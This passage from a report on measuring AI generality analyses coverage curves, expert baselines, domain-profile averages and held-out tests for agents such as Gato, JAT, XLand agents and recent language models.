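Gato's observations and actions form a single sequence, in the order they occur. Gato learned by predicting the actions in recordings, mostly of expert agents that had each mastered one task. To show Gato which task to do, the sequence starts with a short recording of an expert doing it. Gato then predicts an action, carries it out, adds the new observation to the sequence and predicts again.

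### Coverage as a curve

DeepMind reported Gato's breadth as the number of control tasks on which it reached a given score, on a scale where random play scored 0 and the expert scored 100 per cent. Gato passed 50 per cent on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. Eight of the 604 are collections of text or images with no expert score, so the count should be out of 596, which is about 76 per cent. In *a generalist agent new deepmind publication*, a discussion on LessWrong, readers quoted the figure of 450 out of 604 and asked whether Gato might already be AGI.

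The 50 per cent pass mark is arbitrary. The results on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, show how much the choice of pass mark matters.

| Share of expert score | Meta-World tasks passed, out of 45 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44 | 98% |
| 80% | 35 | 78% |
| 90% | 3 | 7% |

At 100 per cent the count can't exceed three, so Gato looks like a broad robot controller at the first threshold and a very narrow one at the last. A similar limit applies to Atari, where Gato averaged 30.9 per cent of expert score over 51 games. If it never did worse than random play, it matched the expert on at most 15 of them.

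Plotting coverage at every threshold avoids having to choose one. If *c*(*t*) is the share of tasks on which an agent scores at least *t*, the area under the curve from 0 to 1 is the capped mean:

∫ *c*(*t*) d*t* = mean of min(score, 1)

This holds when no score is below zero. The shape of the curve also shows how scores are spread across tasks, which the capped mean does not. Suppose agent G scores 60 per cent on each of 100 tasks, while agent H scores 100 per cent on 60 of them and zero on the rest. Both have a capped mean of 0.6, but G covers all 100 tasks at a threshold of 50 per cent and none at 100 per cent, while H covers 60 at both thresholds.

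The curve still mixes breadth with performance, as a count at a single pass mark does. One way to separate them is to divide the score an agent reaches on 90 per cent of tasks by the score it reaches on half of them. The ratio is 1 for G and 0 for H, and it doesn't change if every score doubles. It would still have to be reported alongside a measure of performance.

### How many tasks is 604?

Some of Gato's tasks are closely related. DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person 3D games and mazes, supplies 254 of them, and according to the LessWrong discussion Gato came close to expert level on more than 200. If between 200 and 254 of its 450 passes came from these tasks, it passed only 57 to 73 per cent of the other control tasks. Another 28 tasks repeat exercises from the same suite of simulated bodies. Their input is meaningfully different, a camera image instead of joint readings, but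 the movement to be learned is the same.

The obvious correction is to group related tasks and give each group equal weight, which requires a rule for grouping them. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) counts an agent as a generalist only if it trained on several benchmarks, and as a specialist if all its tasks came from one. Under that rule, an agent that plays 41 Atari games is a specialist. This seems too strict for an agent that has to learn both Pong and a maze game, but it prevents a developer from making an agent count as more general by adding levels to a game it already plays.

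### Experts of unequal strength

A percentage of expert score also depends on the expert. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) presents JAT, an open-source agent modelled on Gato but about a sixth of its size. JAT's overall interquartile mean was 65.8 per cent of expert score, but its scores differed greatly between domains.

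| Domain | JAT's interquartile mean, as a share of expert score |
|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 99.0% |
| MuJoCo (moving simulated bodies) | 84.8% |
| Meta-World | 65.5% |
| Atari | 14.1% |

JAT's Atari result is 37.6 per cent of human performance, nearly three times its score relative to the experts. But those experts varied a lot in skill. The one for the game Asterix scored about 3,700 points, while R2D2 has scored about 999,000. An agent that matched JAT's Asterix expert would get 100 per cent on JAT's scale but less than half a per cent relative to R2D2. The BabyAI expert had an advantage over the agent because it could see the whole grid, while the agent could see only part of it.

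Averaged over Atari, JAT scored 31.1 per cent and Gato 30.9, but these scores are not directly comparable because each is measured against a different set of experts. Gallouédec and colleagues advise "great caution" with such comparisons. The choice of average also matters. JAT's 31.1 per cent is a mean, and its interquartile mean is less than half of that. Papers can also misreport such figures. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* gives Gato's 87 per cent on Meta-World as a success rate, but it is a share of the expert's score, which would equal the success rate only if the experts always succeeded.

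In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network on recordings from 41 Atari games and measured its play with human-normalised scores. It reached an interquartile mean of 126 per cent, above the 101 per cent of the play it had learned from. This is an impressive level of play, but weaker evidence of breadth, because Lee and colleagues excluded games on which DQN had not clearly beaten random play, and the interquartile mean then discarded about ten of the lowest remaining scores. They also trained the network only once, because each run took so long.

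*RoboCat* (2023) reports a robot-arm agent's success rate on each variant of a task. In simulation, the agent performed at most 10 per cent worse than single-task experts in every task family except tower building. This gap may understate how well RoboCat had learned the tasks, because the experts could read exact positions from the simulator while RoboCat had to work from camera images.

### Game-playing agents of 2025 and 2026

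Newer agents train on far more games, usually modern ones with 3D worlds. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, with the players' button presses extracted automatically. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's agent for virtual worlds, whose predecessor followed written instructions in many simulated environments. *GameWorld* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for such agents, notes that SIMA 2's tests included environments kept out of its training. It also describes Game-TARS, which plays every game with ordinary keyboard and mouse inputs, and Lumine, which moves between 3D open worlds but needs extra training for each game. This makes Lumine somewhat like Agent57, which used a separate version of its network for each game.

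*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes Script2Play, in which a coding agent receives a description of a skill, such as aiming at a moving target. The agent then writes a small game that requires the skill and a scripted player to demonstrate it. The developers claim that 150.3 hours of these demonstrations produced a better agent than thousands of hours of human play. If that holds up, hours of training and numbers of games are poor guides to an agent's breadth.

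| Agent | Trained on | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 604 tasks | Expert for each control task | At least 50% of expert score on over 450 tasks |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | 41 Atari games | Human reference | Interquartile mean of 126% |
| RoboCat | Families of robot-arm tasks | Single-task experts | At most 10% lower in simulation, except tower building |
| JAT | Control tasks, text and images | Expert for each control task | Interquartile mean of 65.8% |
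| NitroGen | Video of over 1,000 games | Models trained from scratch | Up to 52% higher success rate on unseen games |
| Script2Play | 150.3 hours of scripted play | Agents trained on human play | Higher scores on two benchmarks |

These agents are hard to rank by breadth. NitroGen's 1,000 games are the ones in its training videos, and an agent can watch a game without learning to play it well. Its 52 per cent gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10 to about 15 per cent or from 50 to 76. It is also the largest gain in the tests, and an evaluator interested in breadth would want to know the smallest.

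The more serious problem with the older results is that researchers mostly tested the agents on the tasks used to train them. DeepMind could have got a perfect coverage curve for Gato by bundling the experts with a switch to choose the right one, because the experts' scores define 100 per cent. Gato's curve therefore measures how much of the experts' skill fits into one network, which is a useful engineering result because one network is easier to run and extend than hundreds. But a long list of passes may only reflect a long training list, and it is weak evidence of how Gato would do on a task it had not trained on. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, likewise treats sharing weights across games and transferring to an unseen game as separate achievements that need separate tests.

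### General-purpose models at a hundred games

Language models that also accept images offer another way to test breadth, because playing games isn't their main purpose. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing such models on a sample of all the games that people might design for other people. It weights games by how likely people are to create them and pass them on, whereas Legg and Hutter weight tasks by program length. This brings the set of tasks much closer to what people mean by general ability, but nobody can list all the games or their weights.

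The sample so far is more modest, at 100 games. Ying and colleagues started from 7,500 games on the Apple App Store and Steam, kept popular and highly rated ones, and had a language model judge which could work as short browser games. The exclusions included games that need specialised knowledge, such as poker. Another model then wrote simplified versions of the 100 games, and people played them and asked for corrections. Only a tenth of the games are public, which makes it harder for developers to train on the rest.

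Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played each game three times, for two minutes each time. Each of 106 people played ten of the games once, also for two minutes. About 11 people therefore played each game, and their median score is set to 100. On this scale, the best model scored 8.5.

That figure is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the hundredth root. Since a single zero would make the result zero, Ying and colleagues raised every score below 1 to 1. This floor has a large effect because the models scored under 1 per cent of the human median on 30 to 40 per cent of the games. Suppose a model scores 0 on 35 games and 27 per cent on the other 65. Its geometric mean is 8.5, like that of the best model. With a floor of 0.1, it would be 3.8. The ordinary mean would be about 18 with either floor. A coverage curve would need no floor.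 It would show that the models passed 1 per cent of the human median on roughly two thirds of the games and reached the median on only a handful.

Ying and colleagues had annotators rate how much each game requires each of seven abilities. The models did worst on games that require memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves. Some of the gap between models and people may come from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. It paused the game once a second and requested the next second's actions, so a model had to commit to moves before seeing their effects, whereas people could react continuously. The pauses also gave the models plenty of time to think, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people. Newer models have since replaced all seven models tested, so the scores describe 2025 models and are probably a poor guide to current systems.

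Other suites differ in the information they give models. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) contrasts Orak, which describes the state of commercial games in text, with *GameWorld*, which shows only the screen of a paused browser game. A model with weak vision could look broad on Orak and narrow on GameWorld even if both used the same games.

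### Does joint training help or hurt?

Goldfeder and colleagues expect a specialist to beat a system that divides its effort among many tasks. DeepMind tested something close to this by training a network of Gato's size on Atari alone. This specialist beat the human reference on 44 of 51 games, compared with 23 for Gato. Training on other tasks evidently made Gato much worse at Atari, although the experiment can't show whether those tasks interfered with its Atari skills or just left less training for Atari.

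Lee and colleagues also found that networks trained on a single game did best. Those networks used different learning methods from the shared network, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of joint training. Larger versions of the shared network played better, which suggests that limited capacity explains part of the gap.

Training on many tasks helps mainly when the tasks are related. JAT reached 90 per cent of expert score on BabyAI after 30,000 of its 250,000 training steps, and Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that the similar tasks helped one another, though they didn't test this. An agent can also confuse similar tasks. JAT never learned the basketball task in Meta-World, possibly because all the tasks there have the same inputs and controls and JAT, unlike Gato, gets no demonstration showing which one to do.

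Joint training can also help an agent learn new games. Lee and colleagues took networks trained on 41 games and trained them further on a small amount of data from each of five others. All of them beat a network trained from scratch on the same data. The fairest comparison is between that network and the pretrained one that used the same learning method. So an agent can do worse than specialists on every game it trained on and still have learned something from those games that a specialist would lack.

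## Measuring unevenness across domains

The overall score of JAT, the agent modelled on Gato, hid large differences between domains. A domain profile shows these differences by listing a system's score in each domain. Several recent measures of generality across domains calculate how uneven this profile is.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a profile of scores across ten domains that is useful for comparing these measures. It defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of cognitive abilities. The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an influential model of how human abilities relate to one another, and they count equally towards the average.

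| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 50 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Mean | 27 | 58 |

Another edition gives GPT-5 a score of 40 for working memory, which lowers its mean to 57. The calculations below use the figures in the table.

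### A family of averages

In an ordinary average, a score of 100 in one domain makes up for a zero in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could then look general while failing completely at memory or reasoning. He replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

*M*ₚ = (mean of *s*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

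where *s* stands for each domain score in turn. The lower the exponent, the less a strong score makes up for a weak one. For a system that scores 100 in one domain and 25 in another, the results are:

| *p* | Name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 62.5 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 50 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 40 |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 25 |

The formula would divide by zero at *p* = 0, so the geometric mean takes its place. Every exponent would give the same result if both scores were equal, so a steep fall in the result as *p* decreases indicates unevenness.

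Fourati averages *M*ₚ over all exponents from −1 to 1 to get a single coherence score. GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent, compared with ordinary averages of 27 and 58 per cent.

### What to do with a zero

Fourati sets a floor on scores, as Ying and colleagues do for game scores, to keep a single zero from making the geometric mean zero. His floor is much lower, at 10⁻⁶. He reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, which is the result if scores run from 0 to 1. But his main formula uses a scale from 0 to 100, on which the same floor would give about 10 per cent.

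The table shows new calculations of how much GPT-5's results depend on the treatment of its one zero, in long-term memory storage.

| Treatment of the zero | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of a millionth of full marks | 58 | 16 | 24 |
| Floor of a hundredth of full marks | 58 | 39 | 36 |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged into one domain | 62 | 55 | 55 |

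The result depends heavily on the choice of floor. Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect, but a test would need about a million questions to detect a competence of one millionth. A floor of one hundredth is easier to defend, and it raises the coherence score by half. Merging the two memory domains has an even larger effect, because it replaces GPT-5's scores of 0 and 40 with a single score of 20, even though the model's answers stay the same.

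The coherence score is also very sensitive to progress in the weakest domain. Fourati simulates a future model that matches GPT-5 everywhere but scores 30 in memory storage. Its ordinary average would rise by 3 points. By a new calculation, its coherence score would rise from 24 to about 55, a larger gain than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Fourati defends this severity by arguing that one weak ability limits the whole system, as poor working memory limits reasoning. He cites the kind of correlation between people's abilities that led Spearman to the *g* factor, but correlations across people can't show how a weakness affects a single machine. GPT-5 can translate a letter without storing any new long-term memories, and the software around a model can save notes for it. Poor memory storage may severely limit a model in a month-long project but be irrelevant in a short conversation.

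He also points out that GPT-5's 24 per cent is close to its scores of 10 to 18 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and a floor of 0.01 would have widened the gap between them.

The measure also treats failure on an exceptionally hard test as a missing ability, even when no score is zero. Fourati applies it to four models' results on 17 public benchmarks, where Gemini 3 Pro comes first with 67 per cent. GPT-5.1, another of the four, scored 1 per cent on MathArena Apex, a set of very difficult contest problems. By a new calculation, its coherence score is about 37 per cent with that benchmark and 48 per cent without it. Yet GPT-5.1 scored 94 per cent on AIME 2025, another mathematics contest, so it was hardly weak at mathematics.

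### Removing the level

The coherence score mixes breadth with performance. A system that scores 20 in every domain has a coherence score of 20, and one that scores 40 in every domain has a coherence score of 40, though both are perfectly even. GPT-5, which is uneven, scores 24, higher than the first system. This suits Fourati, who wants competence in every domain as well as balance, but it means the score cannot serve as a separate measure of breadth.

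Economists solved a similar problem when they compared inequality in rich and poor countries. The Atkinson index, which Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970, is 1 − *M*ₚ/*M*₁, where *M*₁ is the arithmetic mean. Because it depends on a ratio of two averages, it stays the same if every income doubles.

Dividing Fourati's coherence score by the arithmetic mean removes the effect of overall performance in the same way. By this new calculation, GPT-4 scores 0.26 and GPT-5 scores 0.41, where 1 would be a perfectly even profile. These figures still depend on the floor, and a floor of 0.01 would raise them to 0.43 and 0.63. GPT-5 has the more even profile with either floor.

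*ReLE* (2026), an evaluation of Chinese language models in 22 areas, avoids the need for a floor by using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It first adjusts each score for the difficulty of the area, which it estimates from the average performance of ten leading models. This makes the areas easier to compare, but a model's measured unevenness depends partly on which other models are in the reference group. The alternatives *ReLE* mentions are the gap between the best and worst scores and the Gini coefficient, another measure of income inequality.

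These statistics disagree about whether GPT-5 is more uneven than GPT-4. All the figures below are new calculations from the ten domain scores.

| Statistic (higher = more uneven) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst | 80 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 26.9 | 30.9 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Coefficient of variation of the shortfalls from 100 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

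From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the profile became more uneven in points but more even relative to the average score. The relative measure is better if the aim is to separate unevenness from overall performance. But the scores can equally be turned into failure rates by subtracting them from 100, and the last row shows that GPT-5's failure rates are twice as uneven as GPT-4's, relative to each model's average. This is because GPT-5 succeeds in more domains, which leaves its remaining failures concentrated in fewer.

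*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a reply to the ten-domain definition, measures whether a profile keeps its shape when the test conditions change. It calculates the correlation between the original and new scores, and reports any change in level as a separate ratio. This separates shape from level, so the correlation stays perfect if every score halves. But the index measures stability rather than unevenness, and a very uneven profile can be very stable. It also can't be calculated for an ideal generalist, whose profile is perfectly flat, because correlation is undefined when scores don't vary.

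### Scoring by the weakest result

The strictest generalised mean is the minimum, which counts only the lowest score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, so the measure would not show any of GPT-5's progress. Fourati rejects the minimum for this reason.

Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, uses the minimum in a more limited way, within families of tests such as reasoning, planning and tool use. A system receives a separate score for each family, equal to its worst result in that family. To reach a given level on his scale, it must pass a threshold in every family and continue to pass when the tests change slightly.

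This protects against developers reporting only the most flattering test of each ability. But another test in a family can only lower a system's score or leave it unchanged, so systems that take more tests will tend to look worse. Chojecki presents no data, and much would depend on his thresholds. His levels also combine breadth with performance, since a system can pass every threshold by improving uniformly.

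### Profiles without a total

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, avoid the problem of choosing an average by not calculating one. They list ten faculties:

- perception, generation, attention, learning and memory
- reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others

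A large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education takes the same tests as the system, under the same conditions. The system's score in each faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms.

Unlike raw scores, percentiles give all ten faculties a common unit, but they can exaggerate small differences. Suppose people average 95 on an object recognition test, with a standard deviation of 2, and 50 on a reasoning test, with a standard deviation of 20. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a system that scores four points below average on each test is at about the 2nd percentile for recognition and the 42nd for reasoning.

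Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in one or more faculties has significant weaknesses. Most people would also fall below the median in at least one. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten faculties. Publishing the profiles of individual people beside the system's would help show how much unevenness is normal.

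The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition still lack good tests, so a real profile would currently have large gaps.

### Do better models become more even?

Researchers often call an uneven profile "jagged". The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, who said in 2024 that human abilities, unlike those of AI, develop together from birth to adulthood.

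*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why jaggedness might persist as models improve. Gans imagines tasks along a line, with randomly scattered points where a model has the right answer. Between two neighboring points the model has to estimate, and its average error is proportional to the length of the gap. Adding points shortens the gaps and so improves overall performance, but the coefficient of variation of the gap lengths is always 1, so relative unevenness stays the same.

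People who use the model also run into its weaknesses more often than the average gap suggests. Gans compares the gaps to the spans of a bridge, one 2 metres long and the other 8. The average span is 5 metres, but somebody crossing spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long one, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres.

The constant unevenness follows from assuming that new knowledge arrives at random. Developers can instead collect data where a model is weak, which would make the gaps more regular. Gans's gaps also lie between neighbouring tasks, whereas a domain score averages over many tasks, so a model could have the same score in all ten domains and still fail unpredictably inside each one.

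Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, give training a larger role. In their theory, training can change a model only by a limited amount, and most of that change goes to abilities that quickly reduce the training error. Other abilities improve only if they share structure with those or if developers add an objective for them. Shu and Wei define jaggedness as the variance of gains across abilities. As with other raw variances, a larger value may just mean that the model has improved more. They predict that scaling up a narrow objective won't remove relative unevenness, but testing this would require measuring the spread of gains relative to the average gain.

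An experiment on scientific creativity has the same weakness. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of language models for as many distinct ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions. Each model continued until it gave an idea that was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. The best model averaged about 35 ideas per question and GPT-4o about 10. The number of ideas also varied much more between questions for stronger models, from very few to very many, which Mathur and colleagues take as evidence of jaggedness.

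But the range would grow even if a model were equally good at every question. Suppose each new idea has the same chance of ending the list, whatever the question. A calculation for this report then gives a standard deviation of about 10.5 ideas for a model that averages 10, and 35.5 for one that averages 35. The wider range therefore doesn't show that stronger models are more uneven. Mathur and colleagues also found that the leading models had different strengths, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing well in condensed matter physics and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in neuroscience. These differences are more relevant to breadth, although some could be luck, since each subject had only about 17 questions on average.

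### Where gaps remained in late 2026

Comparable profiles of newer models are hard to find. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The best recent evidence is an informal test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, which he described in his newsletter One Useful Thing in November 2026. He counted an AI as AGI if it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which is a form of coverage at a threshold. He judged that Fable "almost" met this standard and called it "Jagged AGI".

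Mollick chose tasks outside the usual areas of coding and video. Fable turned a small keyboard into a game console at the first attempt, and wrote a business plan that would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it. It also rebuilt a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version of the course was accurate but joyless, and the second was childish. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but did not notice either one unprompted.

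A research paper on company registration fees had a similar weakness. On a first reading, Mollick thought it better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but it ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with more analysis and never cut anything. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tests, says that when Mollick asked for a collection of 3D worlds, the system built 328 in two days. When he told it to stop adding worlds and polish the existing ones, it wrote itself an 87,000-word rulebook.

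These are one user's impressions of tasks he chose himself, without a scoring system or a human comparison group, and he says that nobody has fully checked the paper's results. But he saw the same weakness in taste and judgement in literature and research. That weakness might slightly lower several scores in a profile divided by subject, so the profile would still look even. If the profile were divided by cognitive faculty, as Burnell and colleagues propose, the weakness could appear as a single low score for metacognition or executive functions.

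## Game and robot agents tested on unseen levels and tasks

A system can score evenly across many domains because it has practised all of them. Gato trained on nearly all the tasks in its coverage curve, and each of Agent57's networks played the same game it had trained on. Testing whether a system is general in the third sense, on unseen task families, requires a controlled experiment in which the evaluator trains an agent on some tasks, holds others back, and compares its scores on the two sets.

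### A ladder of novelty

The meaning of a held-out score depends on how new the tasks are. Existing tests fall roughly into four steps:

1. A new level of a known game changes the layout but keeps the rules and the goal. CoinRun and Procgen, two benchmarks from OpenAI, use such levels.
2. A new goal in a known world keeps the physics and controls but changes what the agent has to achieve. Examples are Meta-World, the robot-arm tasks that Gato trained on, and XLand, a 3D playground built by DeepMind.
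3. A new game changes the rules as well. The General Video Game AI competition is the main example. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which plays in a later version of XLand, comes close, because some rules change from task to task.
4. A new world may also look different and have different physics. Some of the tests of SIMA 2 and NitroGen were of this kind.

The first step stays within one task family, so success there is ordinary generalisation. The other three bear on generality.

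### New levels of a known game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game built to measure how much agents memorise. A character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels without further training. The small network in the table has the design that DQN used for Atari.

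| Training levels | Small network: training levels solved | Small network: new levels solved | Larger network: training levels solved | Larger network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

An agent that had almost perfected its 100 training levels failed on a third of the new levels, which differed only in layout. Training on more levels closed the gap between training and test scores, but for the small network, about a third of the reduction came from a fall in its training score. The gap therefore needs to be read together with both scores.

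The number of training levels needed to close the gap also varies from game to game. In a maze game, the larger type of network, with a memory added, still had a gap of 12 percentage points after training on 16,000 mazes, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000.

Procgen extends the experiment to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on unseen levels as on the ones they trained on. They recommend a standard test with 500 training levels per game, which is about where agents begin to generalise. As with Atari-57, a separate network learns each game, so the scores measure the learning algorithm.

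Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much as Atari agents train. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. This makes the sticky-actions test on Atari less reassuring, because DQN was still given nearly the same screens in training and testing and might have done badly on new ones.

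### New goals for a robot arm

Meta-World contains 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or putting a peg in a hole. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) designed *Meta-World* for meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks to learn new ones quickly. The easiest test, ML1, changes only the positions of the objects or the target within a single task, so it belongs on the first step of the ladder. ML10 has ten training tasks and five held-out tasks. The hardest test, ML45, has 45 training tasks and also holds out five.

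Yu and colleagues chose training tasks that resemble the test tasks in structure, because an agent that has never encountered anything like a door is unlikely to learn quickly to open one. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) explains that in ML10, for example, an agent that has learned to close a drawer must open one. This similarity makes the test fairer, but skills don't have to transfer as far.

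Meta-World tested three methods. MAML learns starting weights that can be adapted to a new task with a little practice. RL² keeps its weights fixed after training and relies on a memory of earlier attempts. PEARL uses its first attempts to form a summary of the task. On ML45, MAML succeeded on 39.9 per cent of attempts at the held-out tasks, RL² on 33.3 per cent and PEARL on 22 per cent. These figures may slightly overstate performance because they are averages of the highest success rates reached, not the final ones.

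Later results have been hard to compare because the benchmark's reward functions changed without documentation, as McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+*. In one task, success earned a reward of about 1,200 before the change and 10 after it. The change affected published rankings of methods that train and test on the same ten tasks. For example, it accounted for most of the apparent progress from an older method, Soft Modularization, to MOORE. One paper gave MOORE 88.7 per cent and Soft Modularization 71.8 per cent, but when McLean and colleagues ran both with the new rewards, MOORE got 83.2 per cent and Soft Modularization 84.9.

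On held-out tasks, McLean and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between MAML and RL² under the new rewards, and both had plenty of room for improvement. MAML did about equally well with 10, 25 or 45 training tasks. Even 45 tasks may be too few for added variety to help as it did in CoinRun. McLean and colleagues want future benchmarks to fill the large gap in difficulty between ML1, where current methods struggle less, and ML10.

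Researchers still use the benchmark, but not always in the same way. *METTA* (2026) follows a convention in which the agent can see the target's coordinates in ML10 and ML45. McLean and colleagues describe a version that hides them in meta-learning tests. Two papers' scores on the same five held-out tasks could therefore come from agents given different information.

### Millions of goals in one playground

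XLand, from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), has far more tasks. It combines generated 3D landscapes with goals made from about 200 basic relations, such as being near a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. These relations can be joined with "and", "or" and "not" into more than 10^18 goals. The agent receives its goal as an input and earns reward for every moment the goal is met.

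The agent trained on about 700,000 games. The researchers tested it on 11,746 held-out tasks, made from 1,678 combinations of landscape and game, each played with seven different co-players. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, and kept those out of training too.

Stooke and colleagues avoided a single average because it could hide complete failure on a small group of tasks. They divided each score by an estimate of the best score known agents could achieve, and reported the results by percentile. One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at every percentile up to the median and better at one or more of them. An agent that excels at 40 per cent of the tasks and fails the rest gets no credit for its successes. This method measures breadth better than the median alone, although an agent can still rank higher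 by improving evenly on all tasks.

The final agent's median score was 112 per cent, and its 10th percentile was 82 per cent. Scores can exceed 100 per cent because they are measured relative to other agents, not perfect play. The agent earned some reward on 95 per cent of the held-out tasks and on every task that people could solve, but meeting a goal for one moment out of 900 is enough to earn some reward. On the handwritten tasks, where the results are easier to interpret, it averaged 585 points out of a possible 900, or at least 65 per cent of the best achievable score, without having practised any of them.

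### Zero-shot success and learning from a few trials

Such results are called zero-shot because the agent gets no practice on the new task. Zero-shot success shows that the agent's existing skills are enough for the task, but it doesn't show that the agent can learn. On some tasks, no existing skill is enough. If a task has a hidden rule, for example, even a perfect player has to experiment to find out what to do.

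*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, directly tested an agent's ability to learn. The team added rules to XLand that transform objects. For example, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some rules are hidden from the agent. Each task lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and the agent can attempt it several times. Its weights stay fixed, but it remembers earlier attempts.

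The team measured the Adaptive Agent's zero-shot ability by its score when it had only one trial. To measure learning, they gave it up to 13 trials and recorded its score in the last one. This is sensible because the best score would tend to rise with more trials through luck alone. The agent improved with more trials on over 80 per cent of 1,000 held-out tasks. In one task, it tried combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated it more efficiently.

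A comparison agent trained only on single trials got about the same zero-shot score, so that score couldn't show whether an agent had been trained to learn from repeated attempts. The improvement over trials is more informative, but a high starting score leaves less room for it. An agent that rises from 20 to 80 per cent improves more than one that rises from 85 to 95 per cent, even though the second scores higher throughout, so evaluators need the starting score as well as the gain.

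The team also compared the agent with people on 30 handwritten tasks. Both improved over the trials, and the agent's scores generally rose at least as steeply. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also rescaled the results by each group's maximum. This makes the comparison of learning speed fairer but hides any difference in how high the two groups scored. The result supports the claim that the agent adapts about as quickly as people within XLand, after practising there for the equivalent of more than a century.

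People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but the agent could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The agent solved other tasks that people could not, probably because those tasks required complex control.

More varied training helped here, unlike with MAML on Meta-World. Increasing the pool from 200 million to 25 billion tasks raised the test scores, especially at the 20th percentile. The agent's weaker results improved most, as we would expect from a gain in breadth.

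### Games the developers had never seen

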